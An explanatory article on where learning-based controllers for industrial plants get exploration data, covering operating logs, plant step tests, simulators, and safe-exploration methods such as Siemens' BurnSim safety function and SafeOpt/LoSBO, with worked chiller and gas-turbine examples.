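# Collecting exploration data for learning-based control: simulator versus real plant

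## What data does a learning controller need, and where can it come from?

In learning-based control, the controller, or the model it relies on, is learned from recorded data. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, such as a distillation column, a gas turbine, or the chillers that cool a hospital. To run the plant better than its present controller does, a learning method needs data on the effects of actions that controller does not take. Exploration means trying such actions on purpose to learn their effects. Exploring on the plant shows the true effects but can damage equipment. Exploring on a simulator, a computer model that predicts the plant's next state from a given state and action, avoids that risk, but the predictions may be wrong.

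### States, actions and rewards in a chiller plant

A chiller plant supplies the cold water that air-conditions large buildings. Water comes back warm from the building, the chillers move its heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release that heat into the outside air. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tried on two such plants. Their set-up provides practical examples of the standard terms.

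The state is a list of 50 sensor values, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether a machine is on, which the system reads every five minutes. The action is a list of 12 settings that specify which machines run and the setpoints, which are the target values that lower-level controllers try to hold. The reward is the negative of the energy used in those five minutes, so a higher reward means less electricity. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Before the trial, the policy was a hand-written rule program called the Sequence of Operations, which stayed in place. The learned controller only recommends setpoints and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, returns control to the Sequence of Operations when none of its possible actions is safe.

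A controller rewarded only for saving energy may not keep a building cool. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a practice task with no temperature limits, where the best policy is to run no chillers. To keep real buildings cool, Luo and colleagues imposed 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead includes such requirements in the reward, with terms for energy, building temperature and even use of the chillers. Luo and colleagues found such penalties very hard to quantify.

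Each step of operation yields one record of the state, the action, the next state and the reward. A controller needs many of these records, from a well-explored range of states, before it can learn anything, according to Siemens' patent *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*, whose main application is gas turbines.

### Planning with a model, or learning the policy directly

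A controller can use the records to fit a model, a function that predicts the next state from the present state and action, and then plan with it. At each step, the controller takes fresh measurements, tries out sequences of future actions on the model, and sends the first action of the best sequence to the plant. This is called model predictive control. If the price of electricity or a temperature limit changes, the controller can keep the same model and change only the planning.

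Reinforcement learning can work without such a model. In a common version, the computer fits an action-value function, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. Choosing the action with the highest Q in every state gives a better policy. The computer then evaluates that policy using new data, and the cycle repeats. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues works roughly this way. Its neural networks take in the 50 sensor values and the 12 settings and predict energy use over a fixed look-ahead, as well as the 24 constrained readings. At each step the program samples about 100,000 candidate actions, drops those predicted to violate a constraint and chooses among the rest. One reason Luo and colleagues give for this approach is that nobody has to build, validate and maintain a detailed physical model of each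 building.

Learning a Q function instead of a model saves modelling work, but it still requires data in which the actions vary independently of the state. Without that variation, neither a Q function nor a model can learn to predict what an action will do.

### Why operating logs are often not enough

Most large plants already store operating logs, which record the plant running under its existing controller or operators with no deliberate exploration. Using these logs costs nothing extra and puts nothing at risk. However, they can lack data a learning controller needs, as an example plant with one state and one action shows.

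Let x be the number of degrees by which the chilled water is above its target, and let u be the number of degrees by which the controller moves the chiller's setpoint. The true plant is

x' = 0.9x + 0.5u,

where x' is the value of x one step later. With the setpoint left alone, the excess shrinks by a tenth per step; a lower setpoint makes it shrink faster. The existing controller always applies u = −0.4x. Put that into the equation and x' = 0.9x − 0.2x = 0.7x, in every record, for as long as the logs run.

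Now an analyst who has only the logs fits a model of the form x' = ax + bu. Every pair of numbers with a − 0.4b = 0.7 fits perfectly, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Three of them:

| Model | Prediction for x = 1, u = −0.4 (in the logs) | Prediction for x = 1, u = 0 (not in the logs) |
|---|---|---|
| x' = 0.7x (the action has no effect) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| x' = 0.9x + 0.5u (the truth) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
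| x' = 0.5x − 0.5u (the action works backwards) | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The choice of model matters a great deal once a planner uses it, even though both of these models had zero error on the logs. In the model where the action has no effect, the best plan is to leave the setpoint alone, because cooling uses energy. On the real plant, the excess then shrinks by 10 per cent per step instead of 30 per cent as before. The backwards model leads to a worse result. It predicts that u = x brings the water to target in a single step, but on the real plant the same rule gives x' = 0.9x + 0.5x = 1.4x, so an excess of one degree grows to more than five degrees in five steps.

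A longer log does not help, because ten years of data give the same single equation as an afternoon. Random disturbances in the plant do not help either. Pelckmans (2010) works through the general case with noise in *System Identification, Lecture 8* and finds that, under fixed proportional feedback, any change in b can be offset by a change in a. Direct reinforcement learning has the same problem. The logs contain only points on the line u = −0.4x, so the value of Q anywhere else depends on how the fitting method extrapolates.

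Control does not always require a unique model, however. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) examines when noise-free records suffice for a given purpose even though several linear models fit them. In one of its examples, two recorded steps of an unstable plant fit infinitely many models, but a single feedback rule stabilises all of them and so must stabilise the true plant. For optimal control with a quadratic cost, the paper shows that the data must essentially be good enough to identify the plant. By its stabilisation theorem, the logs in the small chiller example are enough to prove stability for only one proportional rule, u = −0.4x, which is already in use.

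Real logs are seldom as clean as this, but they tend to show the same pattern. Luo and colleagues found the logs from the Sequence of Operations too narrow for learning the effects of actions. Continuous plants aim for steady operation, and *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) recommends removing long steady stretches before fitting a dynamic model, because they add nothing to it. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes an oil well for which only historical data existed. The process was in steady state most of the time, so the modellers had to search for periods when it changed. The period they used covered downhole pressures of about 75 to 80 kgf/cm². Soon afterwards, the well ran for a month between 80 and 90, where its steady behaviour was quite different.

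Feedback also makes many standard methods give biased answers, even when the data are sufficient. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) points out that in many production plants and heating systems the controller is too costly to switch off, so the data come from normal operation, where the action depends on the disturbances. In the exercise, students fit models to 10,000 samples from a known system in which the reference signal varied. A model type without a description of the noise came out very different from the true system, even with the right number of parameters, while one with a flexible noise description came out very close.

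Some logs do suffice without any experiment. Shardt and Huang report in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification* that earlier work had shown that data recorded under feedback, with no change in the reference, are usable only if the time delays are large enough or the sampling is fast enough. A delay helps because the action that reaches the water now was based on an older temperature reading, so if disturbances have changed the temperature since, action and state no longer rise and fall together.

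### Persistence of excitation

The small example lacks what is classically called persistence of excitation. This condition requires the inputs to keep changing throughout the record, in enough independent ways that each unknown parameter has a distinguishable effect on the measurements. One large push at the start does not meet it, nor do constant settings or an input that merely copies the state.

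For linear plants, an exact test shows whether the records determine the model. Each record forms one column of a matrix, with the n state values above the m action values. As van Waarde and colleagues explain, noise-free data identify the plant if and only if this matrix has rank n + m, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The small example needs rank 2, but its second row is −0.4 times its first, so its rank is 1. A linear model of Luo and colleagues' chiller plant, with 50 state values and 12 settings, would need rank 62.

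A single extra record can be enough to identify a and b. For example, a record with x = 1, u = 0 and x' = 0.9 gives a = 0.9, and a − 0.4b = 0.7 then gives b = 0.5. Pelckmans lists two general remedies: add an outside signal to the feedback, or let the controller switch between different settings during the experiment. If the chiller controller spends part of the time at u = −0.2x, those records follow x' = 0.8x, which gives a second equation, a − 0.2b = 0.8. The two equations together have only the true solution.

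With noise, larger nudges to the setpoint shorten the experiment. Suppose unmeasured disturbances move the water temperature by 0.2 degrees per step (one standard deviation) and the operator adds random nudges of 0.1 degrees. Least squares then estimates b with a standard error of about 0.2 / (0.1 × √N) after N records, or 0.12 after 300. Doubling the nudges gives the same accuracy with a quarter of the records, but the nudges then add 25 per cent to the variance of the water temperature instead of 6 per cent. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) states the general rule that collecting informative data worsens control performance during the experiment. Pelckmans explains that good control keeps the inputs small, while identification needs them to carry substantial energy.

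Small nudges reveal only how the plant responds near its usual operating point, and most plants are not linear. In Luo and colleagues' data, two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. Nudging a temperature setpoint at 800 tons will not reveal what happens with one chiller at 200. *A novel corrective-source term approach to modeling unknown physics* (2022), a work on aluminium production, explains that the classical criterion does not carry over directly to nonlinear systems, and that the data must instead cover the whole region in which the system is to operate. Feedback kept the aluminium process too steady to cover that region, so the study added random perturbations to its control inputs.

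### Three sources of data

A learning controller's data can come from operating logs, exploration on the plant or exploration in a simulator. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017), which draws on experience at Siemens, describes the usual industrial data as a fixed batch of logs from a safe but mediocre policy. Large parts of the state space are missing from these logs because operators restrict exploration for fear of damage, including damage from supercritical states, where no policy can guarantee avoiding it. *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2017) reports that simulation is usually faster, cheaper and safer, and that it lets the user store a state and return to it to try a different action, which is impossible on a real power plant. The paper also warns that any difference between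 the simulator and the real system can send the work in the wrong direction.

| Source | Truth of the answers | Danger | Speed | Range of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating logs | True for the plant as it was at the time | None added | Available at once, but fixed | Narrow: where the existing controller keeps the plant |
| Exploration on the plant | True | Lost performance, wear, damage | Real time; about 300 records a day at five-minute steps | As wide as safety allows |
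| Exploration in a simulator | As good as the model | None while the data accumulate; model errors can do harm later, on the plant | Usually much faster than real time | Any state the program accepts, valid or not |

Age also affects the two sources of true answers. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose capacity over months and years as scale and dirt build up, then regain efficiency immediately after cleaning. They also report that temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them.

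### Types of simulator

A first-principles simulator computes the next state from physical laws such as the balance of heat and mass. It can give sensible predictions for actions that nobody has tried, provided its equations include the effects that matter for those actions. Building one takes considerable work, and Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants. Three years later, Guo and Barooah (2025) still saw a shortage of easy-to-use open models for this purpose and published one in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*. They started from a flaw in a widely used chiller model. When the flow of condenser water is cut to a tenth of its normal value, that model predicts return water at 90°C, because it has no upper bound on the heat the condenser can transfer. No real chiller would heat the water close to boiling, and the limit for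 protecting pipes and towers is 48.9°C. Guo and Barooah put such bounds on every heat exchanger, so their simulated plant delivers only as much of the demanded cooling as its capacity permits.

Data-driven simulators fit a general function, often a neural network, to records of the plant instead of modelling its physics. They are quicker to build, but they have the same gaps as the records. A simulator fitted to the logs of the small example may well predict x' = 0.7x for every action, and even a million exploratory steps in it would repeat that error.

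A hybrid simulator keeps the physical equations and uses data to set uncertain parameters or add a learned correction. The cooling model in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* is a hybrid. The aluminium work also uses one, correcting a physical model for physics it omits.

Engineers use the term "digital twin" loosely, but it usually means a simulator, of any type, that is continually updated with measurements from one particular plant, so that its parameters follow the equipment as it fouls, wears and is repaired. The updates are only as informative as the measurements. If the small chiller plant stays under u = −0.4x, a twin with the wrong value of b will match the incoming data at every step, so those data will never correct it.

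## What can go wrong when exploration runs on the real plant?

The most serious risk of exploring on the plant is equipment damage. This damage can become unavoidable several steps before any instrument shows a problem, so ordinary alarms may come too late.

### Safe, critical and supercritical states

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens, 2008), written with industrial plants in mind, classifies states and actions by what can still happen after them. It assumes that damage shows up in the reward, so a step is fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold τ. It defines its other categories in terms of fatal steps.

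| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fatal transition | A step with a reward below τ |
| Supercritical state | No policy that starts here can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur |
| Critical state | A guarantee is still possible, but at least one available action is fatal or supercritical |
| Safe state | Neither critical nor supercritical |
| Fatal action | Has a positive probability of causing a fatal transition at once |
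| Supercritical action | Has a positive probability of leading to a supercritical state |
| Critical action | Neither fatal nor supercritical, but has a positive probability of leading to a critical state |
| Safe action | None of these |

A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states and returns the plant from every critical state to a safe one in a finite number of non-fatal steps. A backup policy, the trusted controller that takes over when exploration goes too far, should meet this standard.

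To study the problem, Hans and colleagues wrote BurnSim, a simplified gas turbine. Operators want maximum power from a turbine, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to vibrate, or "hum", and heavy humming can damage it. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. The controller has three actions: decrease, keep or increase. They change the fuel by −0.05, 0 or +0.05, and the fuel stays where it is if a change would take it below 0 or up to 1. With f' and h' as the values one step later, the humming and the reward follow

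h' = max(2f'h, f'/5),

r = 4f'² − ((h' − f'/5)/5)².

The first equation multiplies the humming by 2f' at every step, with a floor of f'/5, so humming grows when the fuel is above 0.5 and falls towards the floor when the fuel is below 0.5. In the second equation, the first term rewards output and the second penalises humming above the floor. The threshold τ is −1.

Suppose the turbine has just reached fuel 0.95 with humming 4. The reward is 3.61 − 0.58 = 3.03, far above the optimal policy's average of 1.166. The controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can. At fuel 0.90 the humming is 2 × 0.90 × 4 = 7.2, and the reward is still positive at 1.27. At fuel 0.85 the humming is 2 × 0.85 × 7.2 = 12.2, and the reward is −2.94, well below the threshold. Every other pair of actions gives an even lower reward on the second step, so the turbine was already in a supercritical state when its reward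 was 3.03.

Even a simple fuel ramp can cause this kind of trouble. In the next table, the turbine is initially running steadily at fuel 0.50. The controller increases the fuel nine times in a row and then starts to cut it.

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward | State reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Safe |
| 6th increase | 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 | Safe |
| 7th increase | 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | Critical |
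| 8th increase | 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | Supercritical |
| 9th increase | 0.95 | 3.35 | 3.21 | Supercritical |
| 1st cut | 0.90 | 6.03 | 1.87 | Supercritical |
| 2nd cut | 0.85 | 10.26 | −1.18 | Fatal transition |

The reward rises with every increase, including the eighth, after which the turbine can no longer recover. If the controller starts cutting immediately after the eighth increase, the turbine still fails at the fourth cut. If it starts after the seventh, the humming climbs to 5.65 before it falls, but the reward never drops below −0.23 and the turbine recovers.

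A limit on the present humming would not have prevented this. An alarm set at 1.0 would let the reading of 0.98 pass, and by the next reading, 1.76, it is too late. A much lower limit would stop this particular ramp, but it would also forbid humming that is harmless at low fuel. The turbine can recover from humming of 5.65 at fuel 0.50, but not from 1.76 at fuel 0.90. A limit on the reward would also fail, because the reward is 3.14 in the unrecoverable case and −0.23 in the recoverable one. An adequate check has to estimate each action's worst possible outcome before the action is taken, as a safety function does.

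BurnSim has only two variables and no randomness, so it can't be used to estimate how often real turbines enter supercritical states. It does show that a very simple growth process is enough to create them.

### Random exploration and delayed feedback

Many reinforcement learning methods explore by sometimes acting at random. In ε-greedy exploration, the controller usually takes the action that looks best so far, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Hans and colleagues point out that such methods always have some chance of a fatal step. In BurnSim, after the seventh increase in the table, both "keep" and "increase" lead to a supercritical state, and only "decrease" avoids one. Even after learning that "decrease" is best, a controller with ε = 0.1 that chooses equally among the three actions when it explores makes a disastrous choice on 0.1 × 2/3, or about 6.7 per cent, of its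 visits to this state. Ten visits give about an even chance of at least one such choice, and a smaller ε only raises the number of visits needed to reach that chance.

Boltzmann exploration makes actions with higher estimated values more likely, but it has the same weakness because it never reduces any action's probability to zero. Early in training, the value estimates can make the problem worse. Each of the nine increases in the ramp earned more than the one before, so a learner that has seen only those rewards will favour "increase". It could discover from its own data that the eighth increase was the mistake only if that data included the damage that followed.

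Measurement delays also make exploration harder. In the Industrial Benchmark of Hein and colleagues, the operating cost of a setting appears in the consumption reading only five to nine steps later, with the largest share after seven. They based this delay on effects seen in industry, such as the slow heating that goes with combustion. If a controller tries a new setting at every step, each reading mixes the costs of five earlier settings. The controller may also move further in a bad direction for five steps before the readings begin to show a problem.

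Particle accelerators pose a similar problem. Operators must tune them under hard safety constraints, but can measure the quantity they want to improve only on the machine itself (Anzalone, 2026). Anzalone's survey, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, lists safety among the field's open challenges.

According to Hans and colleagues, no method can explore safely unless a safe policy exists and exploration starts in a safe state. A plant that already runs under a dependable controller will often meet both conditions, but random exploration can still take it out of the safe region.

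### Costs short of damage

Exploration that stays far from any fatal step still costs money. In BurnSim, a step at fuel 0.20 with minimal humming is safe, but it earns 0.16, while the optimal policy averages 1.166. On a real turbine, most of that difference would be lost electricity sales. In a chiller plant, finding out that two machines use more energy than one at a given load means paying for the extra energy. In a distillation column, a poor setting can put the product outside its specification, so the operators have to reprocess it or sell it for less.

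Wear depends partly on how often the controller moves valves and starts machines. *Turning Data to Models* (Zhu, Butoyi and van Aalst) says that automated tests on large refinery units typically switch each input about every 50 to 60 minutes for 90 to 120 hours, or roughly 90 to 144 moves per input. A controller that chose a new random setting every five minutes could make more than 1,000 moves in the same time. Unless the reward includes wear, training does not discourage it. The Industrial Benchmark therefore subtracts both consumption and three times a "fatigue" value from the reward. Hein and colleagues designed it so that settings which lower the operating cost increase fatigue.

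The plant also supplies data slowly. The chiller controller described earlier has 12 settings. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 4,096 combinations, and trying each once at five-minute steps would take two weeks. The weather and the cooling load change in that time, so the combinations would not be tested under equal conditions.

Nobody can reset the plant, so the controller has to steer it back to a state before trying another action there. Hans and colleagues had to add a route-planning component to their exploration program to do this. Engineers can also run a thousand copies of a simulator at once, but they usually have only one plant, so experiments on it must run one at a time. Serious damage to the plant stops both the experiments and production.

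### What conventional plant tests cost

Process engineers have dealt with problems of this kind for decades. Before putting model predictive control into service on a refinery or chemical unit, they usually run step tests on the operating plant. They change an input such as a steam flow, hold it at the new value, record how the temperatures and product qualities respond, and fit the controller's model to the data. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, report that testing and model fitting often take more than half of the project time.

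The tests are long because the units are slow and noisy. Darby and colleagues recommend steps that last a third of the plant's settling time on average, with some as long as 125 per cent of it. For a column that takes six hours to settle, the steps would average two hours and last up to seven and a half. They also recommend a response at least six times as large as the noise. In *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification*, Zhu (2002) estimates that the traditional method, in which engineers step one input at a time around the clock, takes 15 to 20 days for a large unit such as a crude oil distillation unit. Zhu and colleagues count 20 days of testing as 60 person-days of work, or one person per eight-hour shift, and add another 20 person-days for the analysis.

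Much of this labour goes into keeping the plant within its limits. In *Automated closed loop step testing of process units*, a patent for the control software supplier Aspen Technology, Harmse explains that the project team often has to supervise the unit around the clock so that no step takes it past a safety or operating limit. The team must also keep valves from opening or closing fully and keep tank levels within the range of their gauges.

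Lost production is harder to estimate. Zhu and colleagues write that tests without feedback control disturb the unit and cause conflict between control engineers and operators, but they don't estimate the cost of the disturbance. The refinery at Mandan, North Dakota, processed about 58,000 barrels of crude a day in 2007, according to Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling* (2007), and its earlier plant tests had taken 21 days. About 1.2 million barrels would pass through in that time, so a 1 per cent loss would be 12,000 barrels. Companies accept such risks because they recover the cost through the controller's benefits, which Zhu and colleagues estimate at $1.5 million a year for a large controller.

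Newer methods shorten the tests by moving many inputs at once in unrelated patterns. At Mandan, an automated test of 21 inputs took four days. Zhu reports that on another crude unit, a 14-day manual test had produced a model that controlled the plant poorly. Two automated tests of two days each, covering 13 inputs, successfully replaced the manual test. Zhu's company sells the software used in both cases, so these may be favourable examples. Chemical Processing's *Air Separation Unit Gets Fast Fix* describes a similar test that took three to four days, with the controller left on throughout. An engineer at the plant valued the lower risk of lost production even more than the time saved.

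Engineers choose the step sizes for these tests in a short pre-test, and at Mandan they also agreed on them with the operators. The refinery's control engineer recommended that operators be able to block any test move or change its size, and that engineers check the model's quality every six hours. However, McMillan and Weiner's *Model Predictive Control* (2013) includes the advice to test near the expected limits as well as at the normal operating point, because the finished controller will work near those limits.

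Even with preparation, a test can push the plant outside its normal operating range. Zhu describes a 55-hour test on a deethanizer, a distillation column that separates ethane and lighter gases from heavier ones. In normal operation, the temperature at one tray has to stay within a 6-degree band. The engineers had set the step sizes in a pre-test, but with the temperature control switched off, the temperature varied over about 20 degrees during the test. When it rose too high, an operator switched the control back on, and the controller cut the steam to a very low level. Later the column flooded, meaning liquid built up inside instead of draining down, and the impurity in the top product rose.

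The data were also poor. The engineers removed the flooded period and fitted several models to the rest, but the resulting controller did not perform well enough, so they repeated the test. The second time, they left the temperature control on and varied its setpoint. The temperature stayed within 7 degrees for 53 hours, normal production continued, and the new model worked. In this case, smaller disturbances gave better data because large swings had pushed the column into nonlinear behaviour that the linear model could not describe.

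A controller usually needs more than one test over its life. The Mandan controller went into service in 2001 and ran for about a year before changes to the distillation section made its models wrong, and operators turned most of it off. Darby and colleagues recommend retesting after such changes. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) reports that re-fitting the models of continuous processes still relied on injected test signals, and proposes correcting the models with routine operating data so that tests are needed less often.

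Engineers already run step tests on live plants, but within narrow bounds. Darby and colleagues advise keeping the steps small enough for the plant to respond linearly, while a learning controller may need data from well outside that range. The record of these tests supports careful exploration around a known operating point, but it is much weaker evidence that a learning controller could safely explore further away.

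### The Chernobyl turbine test

The accident at Chernobyl's Unit 4 on 26 April 1986 began as a live test that left its planned operating range. Four of the reactor's eight main coolant pumps drew their power from a turbine that was running down. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the plan called for 700 MW of thermal power, but the power had fallen to 30 MW and the operators could not restore it to the planned level. They changed the procedure on the spot and started the test at 200 MW. They had also withdrawn almost all the control rods, and in this condition extra steam in the core raised the power, which produced more steam. As the pumps slowed, the steam increased. The emergency rods then probably made things worse, because a design fault caused them to raise the power in the lower core as they began to enter it. Two workers died that night and 28 more people died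 of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The IAEA report places more blame on the design than its 1986 predecessor did. No rule prohibited running at 200 MW, and the computer that calculated a key safety margin took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle and was about 50 metres from the control console. The report still faults the operators for improvising. It recommends stopping a test when the procedure no longer works and evaluating any change through a process planned beforehand.

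## How can a plant be explored without entering dangerous states?

Exploring a plant safely requires checking each action before applying it and having a way to return to familiar states when an action leads to an unfamiliar one. Hans and colleagues combined the two in 2008 and tested them on BurnSim, their simplified gas turbine simulation, where humming can grow beyond recovery while the reward is still rising. Later methods check actions differently but depend on much the same assumptions.

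### The safety function

The safety function, R_min(s, a), estimates the lowest reward that will follow if the controller takes action a in state s and then switches to the backup policy. The controller tries a new action only if this estimate is at least the threshold τ, which is −1 in BurnSim.

The hand-written backup policy for BurnSim increases the fuel when it is at 0.4 or below and decreases it otherwise. The next table shows what happens if this policy takes over immediately after the sixth, seventh or eighth increase in the fuel ramp that wrecked the turbine earlier.

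| Last increase | Fuel | Humming | Immediate reward | Lowest reward, including the way back | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 | 0.56 | Allow |
| 7th | 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | −0.23 | Allow |
| 8th | 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | −10.8 | Block |

The controller has to learn these values. Each time the backup policy returns the plant to safety, the controller stores the lowest reward along the way, with the state and action that began the excursion. To estimate the value of an untried action, it fits a quadratic surface in fuel and humming to about ten of the nearest stored samples.

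This is extrapolation, and the true values can fall very steeply. For the eighth increase, a straight line through 0.56 and −0.23 predicts a value just below −1, which is barely low enough to block the increase, while the true value is −10.8.

### The backup policy

A plant's existing controller can serve as the backup policy if it acts safely. Otherwise the program has to learn one from data. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable for this because it maximises the sum of rewards, and a sum can hide a disaster. Ten steps with a reward of 3 followed by one of −2 add up to 28, while eleven steps with a reward of 1 add up to only 11. Hans and colleagues therefore altered the Bellman equation, the standard equation for the best achievable value, so that it tracks the minimum instead of the sum:

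Q*min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q*min(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for reaching it. In s′, the controller picks the action a′ with the best worst case. The inner minimum is the lower of that worst case and the present reward. The outer minimum accounts for randomness by taking the worst possible next state. The backup policy always takes the action with the highest Q*min. By this measure, the eleven steady steps score 1 and the other sequence scores −2.

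The equation also holds if every value is minus infinity, which is a useless solution. Siemens avoids this in its patent by starting the calculation from plus infinity, so that actual rewards replace the starting values in the first pass. The program then assigns minus infinity to every action missing from the training data, which stops the backup policy from choosing an action whose effect nobody has seen. In a state missing from the data, the policy uses the action for the nearest recorded state.

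### Exploring level by level

With these two components, the program could explore in any order. Hans and colleagues had it expand outwards from a safe region in small stages:

1. The program runs the backup policy until the plant settles, and gives every state visited so far level 0.
2. In a level-0 state, it picks an untried action and consults the safety function. It either takes the action or marks it as unsafe.
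3. If the action leads to a new state, that state gets level 1, and the backup policy takes the plant back to known territory. New states on the way back keep the level of the state before them.
4. The program steers the plant to another level-0 state with untried actions and repeats the process. When none are left, it moves on to level 1, and so on.
5. It stops when no safe untried actions remain, or when more data no longer improve the policy learned from them.

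In step 4, the program can look up a route in a graph of the states and actions it has recorded. According to the Siemens patent, this is impractical beyond a few thousand states. The program can instead group similar states into clusters and use reinforcement learning to find a route, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target cluster.

### Results in BurnSim

Hans and colleagues ran one experiment with the hand-written backup policy and a graph, and another with clusters and a backup policy learned from a 324-transition demonstration (the "teacher" trajectory). Neither experiment caused a fatal transition. The table gives the average reward of the policies that two learning methods then found from the collected data, compared with 1.166 for the optimal policy. The step counts come from the patent.

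| Experiment | Exploration steps | Average reward, neural fitted Q iteration | Average reward, dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written backup, graph | About 52,000 | 1.166 | 1.164 |
| Learned backup, clusters | About 98,000 | 1.166 | 1.132 |

The run with the learned backup policy explored a smaller area than the run with the hand-written rule. In many regions the teacher had demonstrated only one, suboptimal action, so the learned policy reduced the humming more slowly. This lowered the rewards on the way back, and the safety function began to reject actions earlier. A weak backup policy therefore reduces how much data can be collected from a plant, even when nothing breaks. Here the loss did little harm because the smaller area still contained the optimal policy's path.

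The step counts are harder to compare. In the graph experiment, the program rounded the humming to the nearest 0.02 after every step, which changed the simulated turbine itself. Siemens acknowledges that this is impossible with a real problem. Even the lower count is large for a plant with two state variables and three actions. 52,000 steps would take six months at the five-minute steps of the chiller plants described earlier.

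These results also come from a simulator, although the method is meant to make exploration safe on real equipment. The Siemens patent's description presents real operation as the main use and simulation as an option "where necessary", while its 16 claims refer only to a "technical system". The patent reports the same BurnSim experiments. Hans and colleagues planned to apply the method to a real plant. They left open how to handle many state variables and how to estimate the error of the safety function.

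### Gaussian processes and pessimistic estimates

A Gaussian process provides such an error estimate. This statistical model predicts an unknown function's value at an untried point, along with a standard deviation that is small near existing measurements and grows further away. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) used a Gaussian process to separate safe from unsafe regions while choosing informative measurements, and derived an upper bound on the probability of failure. They had combustion engines and gas turbines in mind, but tested the method on the task of holding up an inverted pendulum.

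A popular family of methods, named after the SafeOpt algorithm, tunes the settings of an existing controller. Each trial runs the plant with one setting x and records the result. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) describe the central rule in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. The algorithm computes a band μ(x) ± βσ(x), where μ is the predicted value, σ is its standard deviation and β sets the width. It allows x only if the bottom of the band, μ(x) − βσ(x), is at or above the safety limit. Among the allowed settings, it considers those that could enlarge the safe set and those that could turn out best, and tries the one it is most uncertain about. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several constraints at once.

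Suppose an engineer wants to raise a chilled-water setpoint by u degrees to save energy, while a room has to stay below a temperature limit. The safety margin is the number of degrees left below that limit, so a negative margin is unsafe. The Gaussian process prior for the margin has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of exp(−d²/8) between settings d degrees apart. At the present setpoint, the margin is 5. If noise is ignored, the predicted margin after a change of u degrees has mean 5ρ and standard deviation 4√(1 − ρ²), where ρ = exp(−u²/8). With β = 2, only changes up to about 1 degree pass. The engineer tries 1 degree and measures a margin of 4.2.

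| Setpoint change | Band after one reading | Pessimistic margin | Band after two readings | Pessimistic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.41 ± 3.76 | 0.65 | Measured: 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 3.77 ± 5.25 | −1.47 | 3.48 ± 0.98 | 2.51 |
| 2.0 | 3.03 ± 6.36 | −3.33 | 2.70 ± 2.36 | 0.34 |
| 2.5 | 2.29 ± 7.11 | −4.82 | 1.95 ± 3.87 | −1.92 |

The second reading makes a change of 2 degrees admissible, but not one of 2.5. If the margin at 1 degree had been only 3.0, the pessimistic margin at 2 degrees would have been −1.54, and the 2-degree change would have remained inadmissible.

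### The smoothness assumption

Before taking any readings, the engineer chose the formula exp(−d²/8) to describe how quickly the margin can change from one setting to the next. With exp(−d²/2), which describes a margin that varies twice as fast, the same first reading would have given a pessimistic margin of −3.33 at 1 degree instead of 0.65, and the first step would have failed the check.

The formal guarantees need an upper limit on the true function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, which is larger for functions that are large or rough relative to the chosen correlation. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a valid limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, and in their numerical experiments an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. To their knowledge, all previous SafeOpt implementations replaced the theoretically justified β with a heuristic, usually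 the constant 2. This removes the guarantee, and the true function can leave the band even in fairly benign cases.

Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety on two simpler limits, the steepest possible slope L and the largest possible measurement error E. A new setting is allowed if an earlier reading y at distance d satisfies y − E − Ld ≥ h, where h is the safety limit. In the chiller example, with y = 5, E = 0.5, L = 3 and h = 0, changes of up to 1.5 degrees are allowed. Setting L too low is still dangerous, but an engineer may be able to work out a suitable value from physics or a detailed simulation.

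Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the RKHS norm from the data, with statistical guarantees, instead of guessing it. They tested the method on simulators and a real inverted pendulum. However, a finite set of readings cannot by itself rule out a sharp drop just beyond them.

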